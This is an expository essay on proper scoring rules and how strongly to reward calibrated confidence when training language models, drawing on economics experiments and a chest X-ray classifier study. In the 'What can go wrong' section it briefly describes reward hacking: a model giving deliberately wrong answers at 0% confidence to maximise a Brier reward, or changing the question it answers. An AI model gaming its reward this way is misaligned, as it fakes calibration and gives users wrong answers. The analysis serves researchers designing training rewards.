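# How strongly to reward honesty when training AI systems to report calibrated probabilities

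## What it means to pay for an honest probability

Developers can train a language model to attach a probability to each answer, so that a reader knows which answers to check. One way is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. Suppose a model answers a history question and adds that it is 70% sure. The trainer awards one point if the answer is right, but must also decide whether zero, a tenth of a point, one point or ten points should depend on the 70%. For a forecaster with nothing else at stake, any positive number is enough to encourage an honest probability. A language model in training usually has something else at stake, so the size of the number matters.

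The *reporter* is the person or model that states the probability. A report is *honest* when the stated probability equals the reporter's own. A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a reward or penalty. The rule is *proper* if, judged by the reporter's own probability, the honest report does at least as well on average as any other, and *strictly proper* if it does better than every other.

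### Why honesty is the best report

Many reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. Suppose we pay a weather forecaster, in dollars, the probability she gave to what happened. A 70% forecast of rain earns her $0.70 if it rains and $0.30 if it stays dry. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, she expects a report of q to earn her 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q dollars. This is highest at q = 1, so she maximizes her expected pay by reporting that rain is certain.

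Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described weather forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system" because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to predict the weather. His remedy was to score forecasts by squared error. For a single event, the Brier score is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so using the score as a reward requires a minus sign.

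Let the reporter believe that the event has probability p, and let her state q. With probability p the event happens and she pays (1 − q)². Otherwise she pays q². Her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only (q − p)² contains the report. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when q = p. So the honest report is the best one, and the only best one. For a belief of 70% the numbers look like this:

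| Stated probability | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The other term in the formula, p(1 − p), is the penalty for uncertainty about the event. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certainty, and no choice of q lowers it. The reporter can lower it only by changing p, either by learning more about the event or by reporting on a different one. Unlike a weather forecaster, a model that writes its own answers can choose the event, because the event is "this answer is right" and a different answer makes it a different event.

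Multiplying the penalty by a positive number k makes the expected penalty k·p(1 − p) + k(q − p)², which is still smallest at q = p. The same holds for other proper scoring rules, because multiplying every average score by the same positive number cannot change which is largest. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call such a constant "inconsequential". But k does determine how much a misstatement adds to the expected penalty. Saying 80% while believing 70% adds 0.01k, which at k = 1 is a hundredth of the trainer's reward for a right answer. At k = 0, every report is equally good.

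The proof assumes that the reporter cares only about the average payment, which economists call risk neutrality. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of ways to elicit beliefs, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) warn that most of the standard rules fail to elicit true beliefs when people aren't risk neutral. In the table, for example, a report of 50% carries the same penalty whatever the outcome, so a cautious person will shift their report towards 50%.

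The general theory took about twenty years to develop. Good (1992), in *Rational Decisions*, a reprint of his 1952 paper, suggested a way to encourage accurate probability estimates. The rule associated with him is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. In 1956 John McCarthy was the first to state properness clearly. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual subjective probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term "proper" to a 1968 article by Winkler and Murphy.

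Leonard Savage's 1971 paper describes all these rules with one picture. If we plot the average reward an honest reporter expects against her belief p, a strictly proper rule gives a bowl-shaped curve. The average reward for any fixed report q is a straight line that touches the bowl from below at q. Someone who believes p but reports q expects the reward on the line instead of the one on the bowl, and loses the difference. This gap is bigger when the bowl curves more sharply. For the Brier reward, the bowl is −p(1 − p) and the gap is (q − p)², as before.

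A scoring rule uses only the report and the outcome, not the belief behind the report. It therefore can't detect a dishonest report, but it does lower the score a dishonest reporter can expect. For a language model, it isn't even obvious what the belief is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, they note that an answer, once given, is either right or wrong. The probability can only belong to a predictor with limited information or computation. In practice, researchers compare a model's probabilities with how often it is right, which tests something close to honesty but not quite the same.

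### Calibrated and useless

Stated probabilities are *calibrated* when they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and how often it rained. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time, so their high forecasts were badly overconfident.

Calibration on its own is easy to get. In a smaller set of ten forecasts in the same paper, it rained three times. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Such forecasts lack *informativeness*, the extent to which the probabilities separate the cases that turn out true from those that turn out false. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about forecasts built from long-run averages, which are calibrated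 by construction but often too vague.

The Brier score reflects this difference. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score. If we halve his figures, the constant 30% forecast scores 0.21 and the real forecasts score 0.095. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a standard way to split such a score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the events. For the constant forecast, miscalibration and discrimination are both zero, and the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The uncertainty is the same for the real forecasts, so their discrimination must have exceeded their miscalibration by 0.21 − 0.095 = 0.115.

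A forecaster can be calibrated and still dishonest. If she knows exactly which three of the next ten days will be wet but says 30% every day, she is perfectly calibrated. Her Brier score is still 0.21 worse per day, on average, than if she had reported what she knew.

Language model researchers report the two qualities separately. They compute *expected calibration error* (ECE) by sorting answers into groups, often ten, by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. Zero is the best score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right, and it states 50% on the other 40 and gets 20 (50%) right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

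*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The model above gets about 0.63. Halving every confidence it states, to 45% and 25%, raises the ECE from 0.09 to 0.28 but doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences.

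Real models can also do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72. But its ECE was 0.36, because the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning and then wrote it down with near-certainty. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations, had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. Its Brier score was 0.24, no better than giving the same probability for every question. The model was right 63% of the time, so always saying "63%" would have scored 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23.

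ECE is reasonable to check after training but makes a bad reward, because it can favour a less informative report. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, gives an example with two events whose true probabilities are 25% and 75%. If a reporter states those probabilities, each event falls in its own group, where the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, and her expected error is 0.375. If she instead says 50% for both, they fall in the same group. There is a 62.5% chance that exactly one event happens, which makes the observed frequency 50% and the error zero. Otherwise the error is 0.5, so her expected error is 0.375 × 0.5, or 0.1875, which is lower than for the true probabilities. The problem shrinks with thousands of events, but training rewards usually attach to one response at a time.

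### How a reward changes a model

The model is a probability distribution over texts, set by billions of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the training program samples responses to each question, computes a reward for each response, and adjusts the numbers to make responses with higher rewards more likely, which raises the average reward over many questions. The program never shows the model the response it should have given. Damani and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

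The reporter in the proof works out the best q and states it, but training can only shift weight among responses that the model already sometimes produces, and it does so on noisy evidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model sometimes says 95% and sometimes 70%. When the event happens, which is seven times in ten, the 95% response has a loss of 0.0025 and the 70% response has a loss of 0.09, so the overconfident response does better. When the event doesn't happen, the losses are about 0.90 and 0.49. The honest response's loss is lower by 0.0625 on average, but it takes a fair number of samples for that difference to show.

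### Four meanings of "how strongly"

In the plainest sense, rewarding honesty more strongly means scaling up every reward in the system, for example by a factor of ten. This doesn't change how the responses rank. In the simplest training algorithms, it makes each update ten times as large, much as if the trainer had raised the learning rate. Algorithms that rescale rewards within a group cancel this effect.

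Most training schemes give a *correctness reward* of 1 for a right answer, whatever the stated confidence, and a *calibration reward* that depends on that confidence through a scoring rule. The *calibration weight*, k, is the size of the calibration reward relative to the correctness reward. The best confidence to state for a given answer is the same at k = 0.1 as at k = 10, but the best answer to give may change, because the chance of being right affects both rewards.

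The strength of the incentive to tell the truth also depends on the shape of the scoring rule. Schlag and colleagues measure it by the curvature of Savage's bowl, and by that standard proper rules differ a good deal. Under the Brier score, overstating by nine percentage points lowers a reporter's expected score by 0.0081, whether she reports 59% when she believes 50% or 99% when she believes 90%. Under the log score, the loss is 0.016 in the first case and 0.144 in the second, almost nine times as much. The log score also has no lower limit, so a reporter who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Experimenters truncate the scale to avoid this, but the truncated rule is no longer strictly proper. Choosing between these rules means deciding where on the scale honesty should matter most, which no single multiplier can capture.

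Finally, the size of the reward matters relative to what it costs the reporter to change. McCarthy had this in mind from the start, since his weatherman could run experiments, each at his own expense. Noarov (2020) points out in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?* that multiplying a proper rule by two or ten leaves it proper, so the honest report is still the best one, but a forecaster who pays for each simulation of tomorrow's weather will run more of them. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets the multiplier on a log score as a price per unit of information.

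For language models, the counterpart is the *KL penalty*, which many training runs include to discourage the trained model's output distribution from moving away from that of the starting model. (Damani and colleagues left it out.) If the penalty has coefficient β, the ideal trained model's probability for each response is the starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose that, for the event with a 70% chance, the starting model says 95% nine times in ten and 70% the rest of the time. With β = 0.1 and the Brier reward at its ordinary size, even perfectly completed training raises the honest report only from 10% of responses to about 17%. With a reward ten times larger, the share is about 98%. The constant multiplying the reward made no difference in the theory, but it has a large effect here because the penalty did not grow along with the reward.

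### What can go wrong

A badly chosen reward can distort the report, the answer, or what the reporter learns, and the identity p(1 − p) + (q − p)² shows where each distortion enters.

A report is distorted when q differs from p. An improper scoring rule causes this, as it did for the forecaster who announced certain rain. A KL penalty can also cause it by keeping the model close to its earlier tendency to report 95%.

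The expected penalty for an honest answer and the value of learning more both depend on p(1 − p). A reporter who starts at 70% and could find out for certain would save 0.21k on average by doing so. If the effort of finding out outweighs that saving, she reports 70%. Her report is honest and calibrated, but less informative than it would have been if the reward were large enough to justify the effort.

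Rewarding calibration too strongly can make the answers worse. The expected Brier penalty for an honest report is zero when p = 0 as well as when p = 1. Under the Brier reward alone, an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, the highest reward available. Damani and colleagues raise this as a risk of training for calibration alone, particularly in larger models. The correctness reward is meant to outweigh this incentive, and whether it does depends on k. A model that always gave deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence would have an ECE of exactly zero, so anyone tuning k has to watch accuracy as well.

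## A forecaster who must pay for information

An analyst has to state the probability that a project will succeed. Before answering, she can read the accounts, call a supplier or visit the site, but each takes effort. If her client pays her by a proper scoring rule, she does best by reporting her honest belief whether the payment is $1 or $1,000, but for $1 she probably won't call the supplier.

Economists model this choice as *rational inattention*. The decision-maker acquires information only when its value to her justifies its cost, then acts on what she has learned. She may therefore choose to learn very little.

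Whether a larger reward makes her learn more depends on what limits her. In Christopher Sims's 2003 version, she has a fixed capacity for taking in information and chooses only where to direct it. In Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay's 2015 version, she can take in as much as she likes but must pay for it. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the main divides in the economics of cognition. If her capacity is fixed and there is only one event to forecast, she learns the same amount at every positive k, whereas if she must pay for information, k determines how much she buys.

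Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out which patterns of choice are consistent with paying for information, without assuming any particular cost. For a forecaster with a Brier reward, the same reasoning gives a short proof. Let B be her average Brier penalty, before multiplying by k, and let C be the cost of what she learned. Suppose she chooses B₁ and C₁ when the multiplier is k₁, and B₂ and C₂ when it is a larger k₂. Each choice must be at least as good as the other one at its own multiplier:

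k₁B₁ + C₁ ≤ k₁B₂ + C₂ and k₂B₂ + C₂ ≤ k₂B₁ + C₁.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves (k₂ − k₁)(B₂ − B₁) ≤ 0, so B₂ can't be larger than B₁. A stronger reward never makes her forecasts worse on average, whatever learning costs. To find how much they improve, we need a formula for the cost.

### How much learning a given reward buys

The usual choice is *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning reduces uncertainty. For a yes/no event with probability p, the uncertainty is the entropy, h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Mutual information is the entropy before learning minus the average entropy afterwards, measured in *nats* when the logarithms are natural. Learning how a fair coin landed provides ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Evidence that moves a forecast from 50% to either 75% or 25% provides about 0.13 nats.

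Let the forecaster start at 50% and pay L for each nat. She learns until her belief is either 1/2 + d or 1/2 − d, and these are equally likely, because her later beliefs have to average out to the earlier one. Her expected penalty for an honest report falls from k/4 to k(1/4 − d²), so the learning is worth kd² to her. Her net gain is

kd² − L[ln 2 − h(1/2 + d)].

To find the best d we set the slope of this expression to zero. The slope of the benefit is 2kd. The slope of the cost is L times the logarithm of (1/2 + d)/(1/2 − d), which is the same as 2L artanh(2d), where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. So at the optimum

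k/L = artanh(2d)/d.

*Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs* (Csaba, 2021) states a general property of mutual-information costs that gives another way to derive this equation. For any two actions that the decision-maker sometimes chooses, the probability she gives a state when she chooses the first, divided by the probability she gives it when she chooses the second, equals exp(D/L), where D is the first action's payoff in that state minus the second's. Here the two actions are the high report and the low report. If the event happens, the high report earns 2kd more, so (1/2 + d)/(1/2 − d) = exp(2kd/L). Taking logarithms gives the equation above.

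As d shrinks to zero, artanh(2d)/d falls to 2 and no further. Below k = 2L there is no solution with any learning in it, and the forecaster does best to learn nothing and say 50%. Above 2L her beliefs spread out quickly:

| k/L | Beliefs after learning | Nats bought | Average Brier penalty, before multiplying by k | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 75% or 25% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
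| 3 | 93% or 7% | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 98% or 2% | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A reward 10% above the threshold (k = 2.2L) is enough to take her from complete ignorance to 75/25. But she pays about 0.132L for information worth about 0.139L, so she could easily decide not to bother if she slightly misjudged her costs.

Her reports are calibrated in every row, so the expected calibration error is zero whether k is L or 4L. A trainer who looked only at that number couldn't tell that the reward was too weak, but could see it from the AUROC. In this symmetric case the AUROC equals the higher of the two beliefs, so it rises from 0.50 to 0.98 down the table.

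Whether the forecaster learns anything also depends on her starting belief. When k is above 2L, a forecaster who starts anywhere between the two beliefs in the table for that k learns until she reaches one of them. At k = 3L, someone who starts at 30% learns until she reaches 93% or 7%, and gets to 93% about 27% of the time. Someone who starts at 5% is already outside the range, so she learns nothing and reports 5%. The Brier reward therefore gives her a reason to investigate open questions but not to check beliefs she already holds firmly.

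### The log score buys everything or nothing

With the log score, the expected penalty for an honest report is k·h(p). Learning reduces it by k times the fall in entropy, which is k times the mutual information. The cost is L times the same quantity, so the net gain is

(k − L) × mutual information.

She should learn nothing if k < L and keep learning until she is certain if k > L, because each additional nat then earns more than it costs. If k = L, every amount of learning gives her the same net reward.

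Under the Brier reward, the forecaster never becomes completely certain, because a wrong report can lose her at most k. The exponential formula keeps her odds finite when the payoff difference is bounded, which it is not under the log score.

This sharp switch depends on the cost being exactly proportional to mutual information. If each additional nat were harder to get than the last, she would stop somewhere in between. Still, tuning k in small steps is risky because, depending on the rule, a 10% increase could have no effect or completely change what the forecaster knows.

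### More learning from the same budget

Multiplying any proper rule by ten makes it motivate more learning, so comparing the *shapes* of rules only makes sense if they all have the same budget. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) requires that an honest forecaster's expected payment always lie between 0 and 1. In Savage's picture, the bowl has to fit into a box of height 1. The value of a piece of information is the average height of the bowl at the beliefs it leads to, minus the height at the starting belief.

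Chen and Yu show that if the client knows exactly what evidence the forecaster can obtain, the best bowl is an upside-down pyramid. For a yes/no event, this is a V with its point at the starting belief. If that belief is 50%, the V corresponds to a simple bet in which the forecaster names the more likely outcome, then wins 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong. Evidence that moves her to 75/25 is worth 0.5 to her under this bet, compared with 0.25 under a Brier reward on the same budget and 0.19 under the log score.

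The bet best rewards her for looking at the evidence, but it gives her no reason to say how strong the evidence was, because a report of 51% earns exactly as much as a report of 99%. The rule is proper because honest reporting never lowers her expected reward, but it isn't strictly proper, since exaggerating doesn't lower it either.

Nor is the V always best when the forecaster can choose how much to learn. Using mutual-information costs again, with all three rules on Chen and Yu's budget and a starting belief of 50%, the higher of her two beliefs after learning comes out as follows:

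| Cost per nat | V-shaped rule | Brier reward | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 69% | 50% | 50% |

The V is the only shape that motivates any learning when information is expensive, because it pays well for the first small departure from 50%. But it pays no more for later steps than for the first, so it motivates the least learning when information is cheap. The client therefore needs some idea of what information costs before choosing a shape.

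Because the client often won't know what evidence the forecaster has, Chen and Yu also look for rules that do best in the worst case, when evidence arrives in many small pieces. A small piece of evidence raises the forecaster's expected reward by half the curvature of that reward, as a function of her belief, times the variance of the change in belief. If that change could come at any belief, the client wants the lowest curvature to be as high as possible. The Brier reward achieves this because its curvature is the same everywhere. If the forecaster is learning about a coin by tossing it, the log score is best instead. One more toss barely moves her belief when heads is already known to be very likely or very unlikely, and the log score curves more sharply towards 0 and 1.

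Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, calculate how many tosses she would buy. A coin has an unknown probability p of landing heads, and every value of p is equally likely at the start. Tomorrow someone will toss the coin once, and the forecaster has to state the probability of heads. Today she can toss it as often as she likes at a price of c per toss. After n tosses, another one is worth roughly p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2n²), where R″ is the curvature of the bowl. She stops when this falls below c, so for small c she buys about

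√(p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2c))

tosses. To put the rules on an equal footing, Neyman and colleagues scale each one so that a forecaster who knows p earns 1 on average and one who reports 50% without tossing earns nothing. At a price of 0.0001 per toss, the Brier reward then buys about 173 tosses of a fair coin and 104 of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The log score buys about 161 of either, because its curvature is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)) and p drops out of the formula.

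Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the price, so the number of tosses grows with the square root of k. The forecaster's error falls more slowly, in proportion to k^(−1/4). A reward ten times larger leads to about three times as many tosses and reduces the average error by 44%. Halving the error takes a reward sixteen times larger. The response is much stronger in the table for mutual-information costs, where going from 2L to 4L took her from ignorance to near-certainty. She learns slowly from coin tosses because each one adds less than the one before.

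The shape of the rule matters less than this. Neyman and colleagues summarize the shape's effect in an *incentivization index*, which is proportional to the forecaster's average error when tosses are cheap. The index is 0.279 for the Brier reward, 0.260 for the log score, and 0.253 for the best possible rule. Switching from Brier to log lowers the error by about 7%. Because error responds slowly to the size of the reward, a client who kept the Brier rule would need to pay about a third more to get the same improvement.

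### Do people learn more when the stakes rise?

Dean and Neligh (2018) tested this in the laboratory in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. They showed 52 people screens of 100 red and blue balls and asked whether 49 or 51 were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point was a one-percentage-point chance of winning $40. Each person answered 50 questions at each reward level.

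People were right 67% of the time when the reward was 5 points and 75% of the time when it was 95. For 81% of them, the answers did not differ significantly from those of a person who must make some effort to get information. The amount of effort this seemed to take varied greatly from person to person. Some guessed at random whatever the reward, some were almost always right even for 5 points, and others worked harder as the reward rose.

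Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments shows more clearly that people were choosing how much to look. Twenty-eight people chose between a safe 50 points and an option that paid slightly more than 50 in one state of the world and less in the other. They took the second option only 28% of the time when it was the right choice. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points in one state and nothing in the other. With more at stake, people examined the balls, and they then took the second option 56% of the time when it was right. If they had been choosing with a fixed amount of noise, adding an option could not have made an existing one more popular.

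But people responded much less to the reward than the mutual-information formula predicts. With equally likely states and no payment for a wrong answer, the formula makes the odds of a correct answer exp(reward/L). The odds were about 2 to 1 at 5 points, so at 95 points, a reward 19 times larger, they should have been about 2¹⁹ to 1, or half a million to 1. They were 3 to 1. Averaging over people with different information costs could account for part of this gap, so Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy between pairs of rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy responded significantly less than the formula predicts, and in 8 it responded significantly more.

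The prediction about starting beliefs did only a little better. Dean and Neligh told 54 people that one state had a probability of 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%, and used their accuracy at 50% to work out who should stop looking as the odds became more lopsided. About 30% of those who should have stopped did. People also found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, but mutual information treats all distinctions as equally hard to see. The general idea that learning takes effort fits the data reasonably well, but we shouldn't expect the exact figures in the worked example to fit any particular person.

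Caplin and colleagues reexamined several experiments to check whether attention could have been fixed, and in most it was not. In one, people looked at 24 polygons and judged whether seven-sided or nine-sided ones were more common. They were right 63% of the time for a 1% chance of $10 and 69% of the time for a 16% chance, with no further improvement at 32%. In another, 81 people counted between 38 and 42 dots on a screen, and accuracy was about 24 percentage points higher in the top quarter of rewards than in the bottom quarter. When the same people judged the size of an angle, the reward made hardly any difference to their accuracy. People can recount dots, but looking longer at an angle doesn't help much. Caplin and colleagues suggest that fixed capacity may describe tasks like the angle one well.

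People also seem to be poor judges of their own attention. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) asked people what they would pay to make a task easier. Participants offered more when accuracy was worth more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had understood how much effort attention took them. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), incentives clearly affected people's accuracy, yet few subjects consistently understood even the direction of the effect. On this evidence, someone relying on another person's forecast would make too little allowance for how well the forecaster was paid.

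### Why large stakes flatten reports

Dean and Neligh asked participants to make choices rather than state probabilities, and paid them in chances of winning a prize. When people are instead paid money to state a probability, higher stakes can make the report itself less honest.

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, ran their experiment in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, partly because the exchange rate allowed them to offer very large payments. The full experiment had 301 participants, mostly men and mostly current students. Participants considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities between 3% and 90%. For each event, they chose one of 149 pairs of payments calculated from a Brier-type rule, and their choice implied a probability. Because the true probabilities were known, Armantier and Treich could measure how far off each report was.

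In the basic version, the top payment was 4,000 CFA francs, about $9, and people stated probabilities that were too close to 50%. For a second group, the payments were ten times larger, with a maximum slightly above a university graduate's monthly starting salary. Their reports were significantly closer to 50% than the first group's. A third group saw the large payments but knew they would receive a flat fee whatever they chose. Their reports were less biased on average than the first group's but noisier, and they more often ranked the events in the wrong order.

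Risk aversion explains why a large payment could have this effect. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success. She receives 100[1 − (q − y)²], where q is her report and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, so she will choose it if she dislikes risk enough.

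Most people would do something less extreme and report a number between 50% and 75%. Liu and Saona model the dislike of risk by assuming that an amount of money z is worth −exp(−θz) to the analyst, where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. If the top payment is A instead of 100, her best report q for a belief p satisfies

ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[q/(1 − q)] = θA(2q − 1).

The left side is the distance between belief and report in log odds, and the right side grows with the payment. With p = 75%, she reports about 74% when θA is 0.1, 68% when it is 1 and 55% when it is 10. Her belief and attitude to risk are the same in all three cases, and only the size of the reward changes.

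Larger payments make a risk-averse person richer whatever happens, which may leave her less worried about risk, but they also widen the gap between the good outcome and the bad one. Armantier and Treich prove that the net effect on her reports depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how much she dislikes gambles in proportion to the sums involved. If it stays constant as the sums grow, multiplying the payments doesn't change her reports. If it rises, her reports get flatter, and if it falls, they get closer to her belief. Armantier and Treich's working hypothesis was that it stays constant, but the results with tenfold payments contradicted this.

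Risk aversion is only part of the explanation. Armantier and Treich described some events simply, such as drawing a number from 1 to 25 out of 100, and others in ways that required calculation, such as the sum of two dice falling within a range. Reports for the harder descriptions were more biased towards 50%, even when the probabilities were the same. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a scoring rule designed to make honesty the best choice even for risk-averse people, and their participants also knew the true probability. When the experimenters explained the incentives clearly, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports were again too cautious, apparently because people misunderstood what the rule would pay them.

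When θ is known, a scoring rule can account for risk aversion. One way is to start from a rule that is proper for a risk-neutral person and pay, for each score, the amount of money whose utility equals that score. Liu and Saona also find the best rule for motivating research under exponential utility when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. Much like the V-shaped bet, this rule still pays the same for all reports on one side of the starting belief, and the amounts depend only on that belief and θ.

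When θ is unknown, a payment rule can do much less. Liu and Saona prove that, except for reports of complete certainty, a single rule that bases payments on the report and the outcome and works for every value of θ must either ignore the report or pay one amount when the outcome called more likely happens and a lower amount when it doesn't. Such a rule can reveal which side of 50% a person's belief is on, but not whether she believes 60% or 90%. Paying in chances of a prize, as Dean and Neligh did, avoids this limit in theory, because a person who maximizes expected utility should be risk-neutral about chances of winning a fixed prize. The results of Danz and colleagues are a reason to be cautious about how well this works in practice.

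Armantier and Treich also tested forecasters who had a stake in the outcome. Some participants received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened, on top of the payment for their forecast. They stated lower probabilities for the more likely events, and the larger bonus lowered their forecasts more. A low forecast pays more if the event doesn't happen, so it insures participants against losing the bonus. The correctness reward in a language model's training has the same form, since the model receives it when its answer is right.

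### What applies to a trained system

A model trained to maximize expected reward has no reason to hedge in that way, because a certain reward of 75 has the same average as an even chance of 50 or 100. So neither a bonus for a right answer nor a larger multiplier changes the best confidence to report for a given answer. If a language model's confidences cluster around 50%, human-like risk aversion is probably not the cause. But a trainer could accidentally create a similar effect, for instance by capping large total rewards before the algorithm uses them, because a gain near the cap would then count for less than an equal loss.

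Learning can be penalized in other settings too, and the penalty needn't be based on mutual information. If a model can search for documents or reason at greater length, and the trainer penalizes each step, the calibration reward has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty. If k is too small, the best policy is to skip the search and report the starting belief, which may be perfectly calibrated. Even without an explicit penalty, a model has limited capacity and training time, and improving its confidence on one kind of question may use up some of both. A KL penalty, measured in nats, also reduces the net reward for learning.

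The proof that a stronger reward never makes forecasts worse holds for any form of cost, as long as the cost of each option doesn't change with k. It also assumes that the forecaster finds her best option at each k, which a training run may fail to do, that she has no other reward, and that she only forecasts a given event. A model that writes its own answers can also lower its Brier penalty by changing the event, which would count as an improvement under the inequality.

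The theory of costly learning can be tested more directly on a classifier that only has to label a given image, because it can't change the question. Caplin and colleagues mention one such test, in which the predictions of an algorithm trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays were consistent with costly learning but not with a fixed capacity.

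## A chest X-ray classifier trained with different error weights

In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) repeatedly trained CheXNeXt, a neural network for finding diseases in chest X-rays, changing only how heavily training penalized each kind of mistake.

Caplin and colleagues used 112,120 X-rays with computer-generated labels. They used only the pneumonia label, which applies to 1.3% of the images. For each image, the network outputs a score a between 0 and 1. Training minimizes a penalty called the *loss function*, which here is the log score with a *class weight* β. The loss is −β ln a when the image is labeled as pneumonia and −(1 − β) ln(1 − a) when it isn't. With β = 0.5, this is half the ordinary log score. With β = 0.99, roughly the value CheXNeXt's designers used, each pneumonia image counts 99 times as much as each of the others. Designers choose such weights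 because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, and because a network could otherwise score well by calling nearly everyone healthy.

Caplin and colleagues used weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. They trained the network at least 400 times at each weight (the paper gives both 400 and 480), and each run took about 90 minutes. They then averaged each image's scores across runs to reduce the effect of randomness in training.

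### Inflated scores

Unequal class weights make the log score improper. The report with the best expected score has odds β/(1 − β) times those of the network's own probability. At β = 0.99 this factor is 99, so if the network's own probability of pneumonia for an ordinary patient is 1.3%, the best report is 56%.

The scores followed this formula closely. Caplin and colleagues sorted the images into ten groups by score and compared each group's average score with its pneumonia rate. At equal weights the two matched, which means the network was calibrated. At the other weights the scores were too high by about the amount the formula predicts. Single networks of this kind are often overconfident, so averaging across networks probably helped here.

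A doctor who took the 56% literally would be badly misled, but anyone who knows β can divide the odds by 99 and recover the 1.3%. We can therefore separate what the network reports from what it has learned. If two networks trained with different weights have learned the same things, their converted scores will be equally good probabilities.

### Fixed capacity or costly learning

Caplin and colleagues tested two models of what the network learns. In *capacity-constrained learning*, the network has a fixed set of possible ways to learn, and training picks the one with the lowest loss. This is close to how most people imagine machine learning. If it is right, the network trained at β = 0.99 should do at least as well on the 0.99 loss as the other two networks do once their scores are converted to that weight, because their ways of learning were also available to it.

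The table gives the average losses, multiplied by 1,000. The last column is the loss from ignoring the images and giving every patient the best single score.

| Weight in the loss | Network trained at 0.7 | Network trained at 0.9 | Network trained at 0.99 | Same score for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 37.50 | 37.52 | 37.62 | 40.2 |
| 0.9 | 33.49 | 33.52 | 33.62 | 36.7 |
| 0.99 | 13.65 | 13.66 | 13.70 | 15.4 |

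The network trained at 0.7 has the lowest loss in every row, including the two rows where another network was trained on exactly that loss. Caplin and colleagues rejected capacity-constrained learning at p = 0.001. But the differences are tiny. On the 0.99 loss, the network trained at 0.99 did worse than the one trained at 0.7 by 0.05, about 3% of the reduction in loss it had achieved by using the images.

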